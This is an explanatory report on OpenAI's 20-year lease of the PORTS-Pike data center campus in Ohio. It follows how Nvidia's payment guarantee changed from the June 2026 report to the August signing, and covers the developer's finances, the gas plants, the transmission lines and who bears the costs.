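# OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt Ohio data center campus with Nvidia's backing

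## What was reported in June 2026, and who the parties are

On 9 June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was in talks to lease a 10-gigawatt data center campus on federal land in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build the campus, and the chip company Nvidia would guarantee the payments. The parties signed a deal on 17 August with somewhat different terms. OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing load, and Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) reported for Reuters that Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion.

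The site is in Pike County, on and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the US government enriched uranium for weapons during the Cold War. The developers call the site the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus (PORTS-Pike). No computing capacity is due there before 2028.

### The June report

Reuters reported the terms the same day in *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026). According to the report, the campus could cost at least $500 billion to build at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs. OpenAI would lease it for 20 years, start paying only once the site was operating, and control the equipment inside. The first phase would open in 2028. Nvidia would supply the hardware and back both OpenAI's lease obligations and SB Energy's financing.

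A guarantor of the lease pays if the tenant stops paying rent, while a guarantor of the developer's financing pays if the developer cannot repay its lenders. The developer could default before any tenant moves in, for instance if construction runs badly over budget. Nvidia would have carried both risks under the June terms, but the guarantee it signed in August is narrower.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet* and Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* both put the first phase at 800 megawatts, less than a tenth of the campus's 10 gigawatts. Bisnow also reported that OpenAI would take the entire campus.

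The Information attributed all of this to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the discussions. Reuters could not immediately verify their account, and neither OpenAI nor Nvidia immediately answered questions Reuters sent outside business hours. Half a dozen outlets carried the story within days, but they all relied on The Information's reporting and so did not independently confirm it.

News outlets described the deal differently. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, and Network World's *OpenAI weighs Nvidia-backed lease for 10 GW Ohio data center campus* (2026) both describe the talks as "advanced", but the Reuters summary does not. Bisnow reported a price "approaching" $500 billion, which is probably a mistake, since Reuters, The Decoder and Network World all reported "at least" that amount. Bisnow also wrote that Nvidia had reportedly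 agreed to backstop the deal, while Reuters wrote that Nvidia was expected to. Reuters's wording is better supported, because as late as 29 July, eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still considering the guarantee, with no final agreement and no published terms.

Much of the June story was already public. On 20 March, the U.S. Department of Energy announced SB Energy's plan for 10 gigawatts of power generation and a 10-gigawatt data center at Portsmouth in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Federal officials and company representatives broke ground the same day on what the department described as the world's largest AI data center. The site, the developer and the rough scale therefore did not depend on anonymous sources. The Information added the tenant, the lease, the guarantor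 and the price. Network World pointed out that the department had named no tenant in March.

Most of those additions turned out to be right. The August announcement confirmed OpenAI as the tenant, the 20-year term, payment only as capacity becomes ready, and 800 megawatts in 2028. It also confirmed Nvidia as supplier and guarantor, though Nvidia guaranteed a smaller sum than the June terms implied. It did not confirm the $500 billion figure, because neither company gave a total cost for the campus.

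Other outlets also added context that was not part of the report. Reuters noted that OpenAI had paused a UK data center project earlier in the year, citing regulation and energy costs. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Weighs 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease in Potential Nvidia-Backed Deal* mentioned the strain that data centers put on PJM, the regional grid that includes Ohio. Network World mentioned a September 2025 partnership under which OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That agreement is separate from the Ohio campus, though the 10-gigawatt figure appears in both.

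Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Network World he thought a site of this size would take at least a decade to build out fully. OpenAI's August plan allows six years, to 2032. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, whom Network World also consulted, argued that a chip supplier that guarantees its customer's lease is no longer a vendor but a sponsor.

### The parties

OpenAI is the tenant and plans to pay the rent from revenue, cash flow and money from investors. It wants the computing capacity to train its most advanced models and to keep up with the use of products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. In January 2026 it announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy, and that it had signed a lease with the company for a 1.2-gigawatt data center, now under way in Milam County, Texas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also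 an early investor in SB Energy, according to the CNBC story in PORTSfuture's *Nvidia backing $105 billion in financing for OpenAI data center* (2026).

Nvidia supplies the computing equipment (processors, networking and the software that ties them together) and backs the project with its credit. In return, no other company's AI chips will run at PORTS-Pike, and the tenant will need to replace those chips several times over the 20-year lease. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia compares this to reserving scarce components from its suppliers, because good sites with power have also become scarce and it wants some of them tied to its products. Nvidia is also buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares.

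SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and it wants a long, dependable stream of rent. It is a young company for such a job. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*, it started in 2019 as a renewable power developer and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025, when it bought a data center construction and operations firm. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* lists 223 employees. In its IPO prospectus, filed on 1 September, the company reported a portfolio of 8.8 gigawatts of data center capacity, measured as computing load. Only 0.8 gigawatts were under construction. The other 8.0 gigawatts, which match the planned size of the Ohio campus, were under contract but not yet under construction.

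SoftBank has several roles in this deal, and they give it competing interests. It controls SB Energy and will remain the controlling shareholder after the listing, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO* (2026). The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* suggests the listing may slip into next year. SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI. With the software and cloud company Oracle, it is OpenAI's partner in Stargate, the data center program the three announced at the White House in January 2025. The January investment in SB Energy was part of Stargate. SoftBank also rents capacity from SB Energy at another campus.

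SoftBank has a financial stake in both the landlord and the tenant of the Ohio lease, so the rent OpenAI pays is income for one SoftBank holding and a cost to another. SoftBank would gain as both shareholder and landlord if OpenAI prospered, and lose as both if it collapsed, except to the extent that Nvidia's guarantee covered the lost rent.

AEP Ohio, the local electric utility, will build the transmission lines that the campus needs once it outgrows the existing ones. SB Energy will pay for the new lines, which the March announcement put at $4.2 billion. AEP, the utility's parent company, gets a large expansion of its network without raising its customers' rates. It says it could not have undertaken the expansion otherwise.

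The US Energy Department controls the old enrichment plant and is contributing cleaned-up land there; the rest of the campus will stand on private land. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the project as a way to use federal property to add power generation, create jobs and win what he called the AI race. The department also wants new jobs around the site, which it has spent decades cleaning up, and a commitment from SB Energy to offer spare electricity to the grid. The Pike County project is part of a wider push by the Trump administration to bring gas-powered data centers to Cold War nuclear sites, including a former enrichment complex at Paducah, Kentucky, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

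### Gigawatts, shells and guarantors

Developers measure large data centers by the electricity they use, because power is harder to get than floor space. One gigawatt, or one billion watts, can power about 1 million US homes according to Reuters' *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026), or roughly 750,000 according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026). By those estimates, 10 gigawatts would supply 7.5 to 10 million homes, and the 800-megawatt first phase alone would use as much power as a large city.

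Some of that electricity runs the cooling, some is lost on the way to the computers, and an operator keeps some generation in reserve in case a plant breaks down. The power left for the computing equipment is the IT load, which engineers measure in IT gigawatts. At PORTS-Pike, Nvidia (2026) and its partners expect at least 10 gigawatts of new generation to support 8 IT gigawatts, so about a fifth of the capacity goes to everything other than computing.

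The campus was described as a 10-gigawatt project in June and an 8-gigawatt one in August, most likely because the measure changed while the campus stayed about the same size. The August figure is explicitly IT load, but the June reports did not specify which measure they were using. The plan for 10 gigawatts of generation did not shrink between March and August.

"Land, power and shell" is the industry's phrase for a data center's site, electricity supply and buildings, without the computers. SB Energy is responsible for all three at the Ohio campus. The $500 billion in The Information's report also included the chips. A building and its power connection can be used for decades, but an AI chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, and Nvidia expects to refit the Ohio halls with each new generation.

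Under the lease, OpenAI pays nothing until capacity is ready, so SB Energy must raise the construction money years before it can recover it from rent. Repayment of any loan for the project therefore depends on OpenAI. The loan is safe if OpenAI pays rent for 20 years, but if it stops after five, the lender has a claim on a very large, specialized set of buildings in rural Ohio and has to hope that another company wants them at a similar rent.

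SB Energy, the developer, had a net loss of $3.21 billion on revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Even 1% of the reported $500 billion would be $5 billion, about 18 times the company's annual revenue at that pace.

Lenders therefore prefer a tenant with an investment-grade credit rating, one high enough that they consider default unlikely. The big cloud companies have such ratings and can sign for their own sites. AI labs are in a different position. Nvidia, which has an interest in the argument, says many of its customers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support, and cannot finance sites of this kind by themselves. A guarantor, a stronger company that promises to pay if the tenant does not, can fill this gap. The lender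 can then judge the covered part of the deal by Nvidia's ability to pay instead of OpenAI's, and should be willing to lend more, or at a lower interest rate.

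## How the terms changed between the report and the August signing

The June report did not give the size of Nvidia's guarantee. The first figure appeared on 26 July, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. Three weeks later, Nvidia signed a guarantee for less than half that amount, covering only about half of the campus.

### The $250 billion proposal

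According to GovConWire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, a detailed summary of the Journal's story, Nvidia would have backed both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's construction debt. Nvidia was separately discussing an arrangement to finance OpenAI's chip purchases that could reach $350 billion. The Journal's unnamed sources said that the terms were unsettled and that the deal could still collapse.

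eWeek warned readers not to add the two sums and call the result a $600 billion investment, since Nvidia might never have to pay on the guarantee and the equipment financing would be a separate obligation. eWeek also pointed out that the companies had not disclosed how long the guarantee would last, what would trigger a payment or how much Nvidia could lose at most. The $250 billion may therefore have been a firm ceiling or only a rough total of the debts and rent behind the project, and any comparison with the sum Nvidia signed for in August is approximate.

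Investors reacted badly, and by late morning on Monday 27 July Nvidia's shares were down 4.5%, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so the fall erased about $225 billion of market value, nearly as much as the proposed $250 billion guarantee. Nvidia could have lost the full guarantee only if OpenAI had defaulted early and nobody else had wanted the site. Shareholders were probably reacting to more than the expected loss on one campus. They had just learned of the $350 billion chip talks, and on the same Monday Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

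The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds also rose. These contracts work like insurance against a borrower's default, and they cost more when investors think default has become more likely. Axios, citing ICE Data Services figures obtained by Bloomberg, reported that the rise was the largest within a day since active trading in the swaps began in November. Bondholders had a direct reason to care, because paying out on a large guarantee could leave Nvidia with less cash to repay them.

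### Other companies interested in the site

The Journal reported that OpenAI had competition for the campus. Its sources said Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each recently approached Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the site. The US government controls the electricity that will supply the campus, and Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get it.

This reporting comes only from one newspaper's unnamed sources. It suggests that the three companies were interested, but doesn't show that they bid. An approach to a cabinet secretary could be anything from an inquiry to a serious offer, and GovConWire mentions no terms, no amount of capacity and no talks between the three companies and SB Energy. OpenAI, by contrast, had already spent several weeks in advanced discussions over a lease.

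If the interest was serious, it would help explain why Nvidia was willing to back OpenAI, since a different tenant might have filled the buildings with another company's chips. Dey noted that, in the week of the June report, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a $35 billion expansion for Anthropic that would use Broadcom chips. As late as 29 July, eWeek could find no announced commitment to put Nvidia's equipment in the Ohio campus. Nvidia obtained that commitment in the August deal, which also included the guarantee. The link between the commitment and the guarantee is conjecture, but Nvidia describes the deal as a way to secure the site for its own chips.

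### From $250 billion to $105 billion

On Friday 14 August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia now expected to guarantee less than $120 billion at first, and only for the first phase. Under the new proposal, Nvidia would back half of the project and decide about the rest later, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still negotiating a binding lease for all 10 gigawatts.

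On Saturday 15 August, The Information reported that Nvidia might invest as much as $3 billion in SB Energy, half on signing and half when the developer listed its shares. On Sunday it published a briefing headlined *Nvidia Nears Deal to Guarantee Roughly $100 Billion in Credit for OpenAI*. The companies signed on Monday. Nvidia disclosed a $105 billion cap on its guarantee in a filing with the US securities regulator and announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, the amount The Information had reported for signing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, which draws on SB Energy's September prospectus, puts Nvidia's commitment at $3 billion in two transactions, consistent with The Information's report.

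Most of the drop from $250 billion came from Nvidia covering less of the campus. If the July figure applied evenly to all 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, about $133 billion of it was for the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia agreed to cover. On that assumption, the reduced coverage explains about $117 billion of the $145 billion drop. The other $28 billion would have to come from narrower terms or a lower estimate of the costs.

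The terms became narrower. In June and July, reporters described a guarantee that included SB Energy's construction debt. The signed guarantee applies to each building only once it is finished, so SB Energy and its lenders carry the risk that construction fails or runs over budget. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) treats this change as more important than the smaller sum. Its headline goes too far, because Nvidia says it is supporting defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the value of the buildings.

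### Why the guarantee shrank

The Journal's sources said Nvidia made the change because investors were worried about how much risk it was taking on. The Next Web tied the cut directly to the fall in the share price and argued that nothing about the campus had changed in the three weeks between the two reports. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) also linked the cut to investors' unease about Nvidia paying to create demand for its own chips.

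Nvidia has a reason not to confirm this account, and its August announcement does not mention the larger figure. The company did not respond to Reuters on 14 August or to Hong's questions after the signing. The account therefore depends on unnamed sources and the order of events.

It is still plausible, because both the proposed and the signed guarantees were far larger than any Nvidia had given before. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company's guarantees on other partners' data center leases exposed it to at most $3.5 billion in total. The July proposal was about 70 times that amount, and the signed cap is 30 times. Investors also find such promises hard to value. Much of the AI industry's new debt does not appear on the big technology companies' balance sheets. Morgan Stanley analysts cited in Semafor's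 *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026) said increasingly convoluted credit arrangements made it harder to judge how much those companies might owe.

The construction schedule also gave Nvidia a practical reason to guarantee only part of the campus, though investor pressure remains the better explanation for why it changed its mind within three weeks. Nvidia expects its guarantee to take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, while OpenAI expects construction to continue until 2032. By deciding on the later buildings separately, Nvidia can see whether OpenAI is paying its rent before it promises more. But the campus was always going to open in phases, and Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for all of it in July.

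Nvidia had hesitated over a deal with OpenAI before. The companies' September 2025 agreement, under which Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion, stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts, according to The Next Web. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI by this July.

### The part of the campus without a guarantee

Nvidia's decision left 3.75 IT gigawatts, or 47% of the planned computing load, without a guarantor. OpenAI has leased that capacity anyway. It says its agreement covers about 8 IT gigawatts, the entire planned load.

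Nvidia has an option to extend its guarantee to the rest of the campus. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reports from the prospectus that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines. At the signed deal's rate per gigawatt, that company would have to guarantee about $93 billion. Few companies could credibly promise lenders that much, and those that could may want the computing capacity for themselves.

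The buildings without a guarantee are probably due last, since Nvidia expects its existing guarantee to be fully in effect by 2030. They also depend on power plants and transmission lines that do not exist yet. Lenders will therefore have no guarantee from Nvidia for the part of the campus where construction is most uncertain.

### The June report and the signed deal compared

The June column below draws on Dey and The Decoder. The August column draws on the announcements by Nvidia and OpenAI and on the cap Nvidia disclosed in its filing.

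| Term | Reported on 9 June | Signed on 17 August | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10 gigawatts, measure not specified | About 8 IT gigawatts, served by at least 10 gigawatts of generation | Confirmed, in a different measure |
| Land | Federal | Federal and private | Changed |
| Lease length | 20 years | 20 years | Confirmed |
| Start date | First 800 megawatts in 2028 | First 800 megawatts in 2028 | Confirmed |
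| Scope of the guarantee | OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing | Part of the lease and power payments, and a minimum value for finished buildings, on the first 4.25 IT gigawatts | Changed |
| Size of the guarantee | No figure | Capped at $105 billion | Undisclosed in June |
| Nvidia's equity investment | None mentioned | $1.5 billion in SB Energy | Undisclosed in June |
| Chip exclusivity | Nvidia to supply hardware, exclusivity not mentioned | Nvidia the exclusive supplier | Undisclosed in June |
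| Total cost | At least $500 billion | No figure | Undisclosed in August |

The change in the land may be a correction to the reporting rather than a change of plan. *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, the developer SB Energy's application for federal help with permits, placed the complex next to the Energy Department's site.

Accounts also differ on what the exclusivity covers. Nvidia and OpenAI both say it covers the whole campus, while The Next Web and Hong limit it to the first phase. Kress spoke of exclusivity in connection with the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia is guaranteeing, and said it was "subject to limited exceptions". The companies' joint position is the better guide to what they intend, but it doesn't settle whether another guarantor for the second half could insist on different chips.

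### Ten gigawatts or eight, and ten years or twenty

The 10-gigawatt figure describes the campus's power generation, and the 8-gigawatt figure describes its computing load. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a statement from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, uses both figures, saying that SB Energy will build a "10 GW data center" and that OpenAI will be the customer for 8 IT gigawatts. SB Energy also used the 10-gigawatt figure in its permit notice, so reporters who wrote of a 10-gigawatt data center were following the developer's usage.

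Nvidia's guarantee covers 4.25 of the campus's 8 IT gigawatts, or 53%. Dividing 4.25 by 10 gives 43%, which understates the guarantee because it mixes the two measures. Nvidia did not reduce its share between 14 and 17 August, since the Journal's "half" of 10 gigawatts is roughly the same portion of the site as the signed 4.25 IT gigawatts.

The lease runs for 20 years, as OpenAI's announcement and statements from Nvidia and Kirkland & Ellis confirm. Axios wrote on the day of the signing that OpenAI had announced a 10-year lease, a term that would roughly halve the rent OpenAI has agreed to pay. Axios also put the campus in central Ohio, although Pike County is in the south of the state. OpenAI will take over the buildings in stages, with a separate 20-year lease starting as each is ready. If the last building opens in 2032 as planned, OpenAI will pay rent in Pike County until about 2052.

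## The site and its power supply

Most of the 17 buildings that SB Energy has agreed to lease to OpenAI will stand on private land. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) compares the number of buildings in SB Energy's prospectus with state permit records from September and October. Nine buildings would hold 4,248 megawatts of computing equipment, which matches the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia is guaranteeing, and eight more would hold 3,776 megawatts. Both groups average 472 megawatts per building, so SB Energy probably plans to use one design for all of them.

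### The enrichment plant and the land around it

The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Operators pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and molecules containing the lighter, fissile uranium passed through slightly faster. The method needed so much electricity that in the 1950s a group of utilities built two coal-fired power stations to supply it. Enrichment stopped in 2001. The government has since spent billions of dollars on decontamination, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank’s 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*. The Energy Department chose Portsmouth as one of 16 federal sites that might suit data centers.

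In March the Department of Energy announced that it was leasing part of the site to an SB Energy affiliate. According to a department fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026), the developer also committed to "paying for accelerated cleanup and remediation". *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (Department of Energy, 2026), a blog post from four days later, says only that SB Energy would "help fund" the faster cleanup. Neither document gives the amount the developer will contribute, or the rent and length of the land lease, so it is hard to judge how much of the federal cleanup bill the developer is taking over.

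Federal land appears to make up about 7% of the campus. The department expected the first phase to occupy 189 acres of its site, and SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice* describes about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. The department could lease out more land as the cleanup advances. Salley found six of the data center buildings in plans for land near Bobo Road, and another computing proposal along Dutch Run Road.

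The department's lease can speed up the first phase at most, although the department presented it as a way to speed up development. In its notice, SB Energy asked for federal help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for the private land but requested no permitting support from the Energy Department. A spokesman for the Ohio Power Siting Board, which must approve large power plants and transmission lines, said the board's consensus was that its authority still applied on the federally owned site, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*.

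### From the existing grid to new gas plants

The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, can run largely on AEP's existing network in the area. The old plant used a lot of electricity, which is probably one reason the network is strong enough. The later buildings need new gas plants, a pipeline to supply them and new high-voltage lines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) gives most of the schedule as of August. In October, PJM, the regional grid operator, filed totals of about 10 gigawatts of data center load and 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation (Howland, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, 2026).

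| Part of the supply | Planned date | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| First 800 megawatts, on AEP's existing network | 2028 | Site work under way since spring |
| First gas plant, up to 1.77 gigawatts | Construction from early 2027, first operation in the third quarter of 2028 | In state environmental filings; also needs a siting certificate |
| Other gas plants, about 8.4 gigawatts | In time for buildings due by 2032 | In PJM's October filing, for study |
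| Gas pipeline, 33 miles | In time for the plants it will feed | Proposed |
| 765-kilovolt line, about 50 miles | 2029, unconfirmed | Preferred route chosen; siting approval outstanding in August |

The first gas plant, the PORTS Energy Center, has already been delayed slightly. In the spring, Rich Hossfield, SB Energy's co-chief executive, said construction of the first power plants would start in 2026, New Project Media reported. By August, the planned start was the first quarter of 2027. The plant's planned capacity also fell, from about 2 gigawatts in August to 1.77 gigawatts in the October records that Salley examined.

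The remaining schedule is very tight, with about 18 months between the start of construction and the first commercial power. New Project Media reports that a rival developer allows about three and a half years for its 1.45-gigawatt gas plant elsewhere in Ohio. SB Energy may be able to move faster because its plant combines simple-cycle and combined-cycle units. In a simple-cycle unit, a gas turbine drives a generator and the hot exhaust goes to waste. A combined-cycle unit uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which saves fuel but takes longer to build. SB Energy plans to open the plant in phases, so it could run the simple-cycle units first and pay more for fuel at first.

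SB Energy has made more progress on turbines, which are scarce because of the rush to build gas plants for data centers. Hossfield said in the spring that the company had reserved delivery slots. The agreement that PJM filed in October includes a full list of 77 turbines, all from the American manufacturer GE Vernova, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026). A reservation is not a firm order, though, and a list in a grid study doesn't show how many turbines SB Energy has bought. The turbines total 10.2 gigawatts, an average of 132 megawatts each. GE Vernova's largest models produce over 400 megawatts, so the list must include many smaller machines, which would suit a developer trying to build quickly.

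The pipeline is at an earlier stage. If all 10.2 gigawatts of generating capacity were as efficient as a modern combined-cycle plant, it would burn roughly 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and more if much of it stayed simple-cycle. The new interstate pipeline promised in the March fact sheet needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Salley found a proposal for a 33-mile pipeline in the autumn's records, but no sign that every part of the project had final approval.

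AEP Ohio's main new line would run from a proposed substation called Baku, in Pike County, to the existing Gavin substation near the Ohio River in Gallia County. The 765-kilovolt line would carry far more power than the 345-kilovolt lines common in the region. The $4.2 billion plan also includes four substations. Data Center Frontier reported in August that AEP had held public meetings in the spring and then picked a preferred route. The 2029 date comes from Rallies' *AEP Ohio to Install $4.2B 765-kV Transmission*, an automated stock-market summary, and deserves little weight until AEP Ohio confirms it.

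### The route around PJM's queue

New power plants in the region normally join PJM's interconnection queue, in which engineers study how each plant would affect the grid before it may connect. In testimony to Ohio lawmakers in May, PJM (2026) counted 121 Ohio projects, totaling 13.8 gigawatts, that were under study or had connection agreements. The combined capacity of SB Energy's plants would equal nearly three-quarters of that total.

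On 15 June, six days after The Information reported on the lease, an official at the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) wrote to PJM's chief executive to request a rarely used procedure called the state agreement approach, which New Jersey had used to plan lines for offshore wind farms. Marcellus Drilling News obtained the letter when the request appeared on PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026) for 8 September, and reported on it in *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026). On 13 October PJM filed a signed study agreement with FERC, under which the gas plants bypass the queue.

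PJM still has to do the engineering study, and the agreement does not authorize anyone to build the lines. But it removes a delay that could have lasted years, and it lets PJM's engineers study the load, plants and lines together, which makes sense because each part is useless without the others. It also moves one developer's plants ahead of other companies' projects at a state's request.

Under another PJM proposal, new large users that connect after 1 June 2027 would have to bring their own generating capacity or risk losing power when the grid is under stress. PUCO supports such a rule for data centers and has asked FERC to exempt traditional manufacturers. The first Ohio buildings are due in 2028, and the first gas plant is due to start running in the third quarter of that year. If the buildings open before the plant is running, PJM could cut power to 800 megawatts of OpenAI's computers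 on the hottest and coldest days. Once complete, the plant would have a capacity of 1.77 gigawatts, about twice what the first phase needs.

### Ten gigawatts of generation, eight of computing

PJM's October figures put the campus's own load at about 10 gigawatts, so cooling and losses would account for all 2 gigawatts that the computers do not use. That is plausible as a peak, because OpenAI has chosen air cooling with a closed water loop, which saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather. The campus would draw less on a mild day.

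On these figures, the gas plants' capacity exceeds the load by only about 0.2 gigawatts, enough to cover the loss of one average turbine from the list but not two. Plants also shut for maintenance, and gas turbines produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power. The campus will therefore need PJM's grid for backup even after SB Energy has built every plant. The true margin may be wider, because both figures are rounded and developers often request a larger connection than they end up using.

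The campus would consume 88 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year if it ran constantly at 10 gigawatts, or about 70 terawatt-hours at a more realistic average of 80% of that peak. Ohio's homes, businesses and factories buy about 150 terawatt-hours a year, according to US Energy Information Administration data, so the campus would use about half as much electricity as the whole state does now. The new plants would also increase Ohio's reliance on gas, which already accounts for 55% of the state's generating capacity, according to PJM's *2025 Ohio State Infrastructure Report* (2026).

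### The Japanese money

The federal government says $33.3 billion of the funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants comes from Japan. The money is part of a trade deal in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and the Trump administration lowered tariffs on Japanese goods. According to Power Magazine, the Ohio plants were one of three projects in the first tranche, worth $36 billion. They account for more than 90% of it.

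Sources differ on who is providing the money. EnergyTech's *DOE Partners with Softbank and AEP Ohio* (2026) says SoftBank itself is investing close to $33 billion, while the Energy Department mentioned only "Japanese funding". The department's version fits the trade deal better. Under the memorandum that the US and Japan signed in September 2025, Japan funds projects that the US president selects, and Japanese officials have described most of the money as loans and loan guarantees from two state-owned institutions, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance. If so, SoftBank's role would be to develop the plants. It has also assembled a group of Japanese and American companies, the Portsmouth Consortium, to take part in the work.

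It is less clear who will own the plants. Under the memorandum's general terms, the US government sets up a special company for each investment. The two countries share that company's free cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, and after that the United States takes 90%. If the Ohio plants follow those terms, the federal government will have a direct financial interest in how much the campus pays for electricity. That interest would also explain why Commerce Secretary Lutnick had a say in which AI company got the site. But the March fact sheet names SoftBank and SB Energy as the builders without naming an owner, and the developer of the first plant is a company called Portsmouth Gas DevCo. Power Magazine noted in February that neither the government nor the developer had disclosed the financing structure.

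The sum works out at about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Assuming, for illustration, repayment over 20 years at 5% interest, payments would be about $2.7 billion a year. If the plants ran at 80% of capacity, that would add roughly 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour, before fuel, staff and transmission. The gas plants and the lines together cost $37.5 billion, only 7.5% of the $500 billion that The Information reported for the campus. They matter because of the schedule, since a late plant or line could leave far more expensive buildings and chips idle.

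### Who pays for the grid

The U.S. Department of Energy promised in March that the project would come "at no cost to American families" and would lower electricity costs in the region. Abhijeet Sathe, a co-chief executive of SB Energy, told an industry conference in August that the company would "generate an electron for an electron" and pay for all the project's transmission, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026).

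The main protection already in force is a special tariff for data centers. PUCO (2025) ordered AEP Ohio to create the tariff in July 2025, when the commission adopted a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. For up to 12 years, large new data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford this, and pay a fee if they leave early. In *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs*, Zuckerman (2025) reported that ratepayer advocates claimed the order as a victory.

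Twelve years is a long commitment for a data center, but it is shorter than OpenAI's 20-year leases and the several decades a utility usually takes to pay off a power line. The gap would matter a good deal if AEP Ohio financed the lines and billed SB Energy over time, but not if SB Energy paid the $4.2 billion up front, because AEP Ohio would then have nothing left to recover. The March fact sheet is consistent with either arrangement. SB Energy has "committed to paying for that infrastructure", but the two companies "will agree to a dedicated data center rate structure" that recovers the costs of the plants and lines from the project. AEP has a reason to prefer financing the lines itself, since regulated utilities generally earn a profit only on money they have invested.

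PJM usually spreads part of the cost of its largest lines across the region. Under the state agreement approach, however, a state may add a line to PJM's plan only if it agrees to assume the cost, according to PJM's *The State Agreement Approach* (2025). This leaves customers in states such as Pennsylvania and Virginia better protected from the cost. Ohio's customers depend on the state passing the whole bill to SB Energy, and on SB Energy being able to pay it. October's agreement covers only the study. New Jersey also signed a study agreement first and decided later which lines to fund, so the contract that matters most to Ohio households is probably still to come.

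The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, warned in its *Stakeholder Comments and Information Requests* (2026) that existing customers may have to pay for unneeded power lines if new load "fail[s] to show up as projected". The comments concern other Ohio projects and do not mention the campus, but the argument applies to it. Utilities used to build most local lines to replace old equipment or fix known faults, but they now build many for customers who have yet to arrive. The office asked utilities to disclose whether each customer had signed a binding agreement, and to build in phases as the demand appears.

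PORTS-Pike passes the first of those tests better than most projects, because OpenAI has signed leases for the entire computing load. But all of the demand comes from that one company, and OpenAI has made the later phases conditional on permits, financing and available power. Data Center Frontier's argument in March that utilities do not plan 765-kilovolt lines for speculative demand is therefore too reassuring. AEP Ohio can add substations as buildings open, but it must build the 50-mile line in full. Nvidia's guarantee of some power payments should help if OpenAI defaults, but it covers only about half of the campus.

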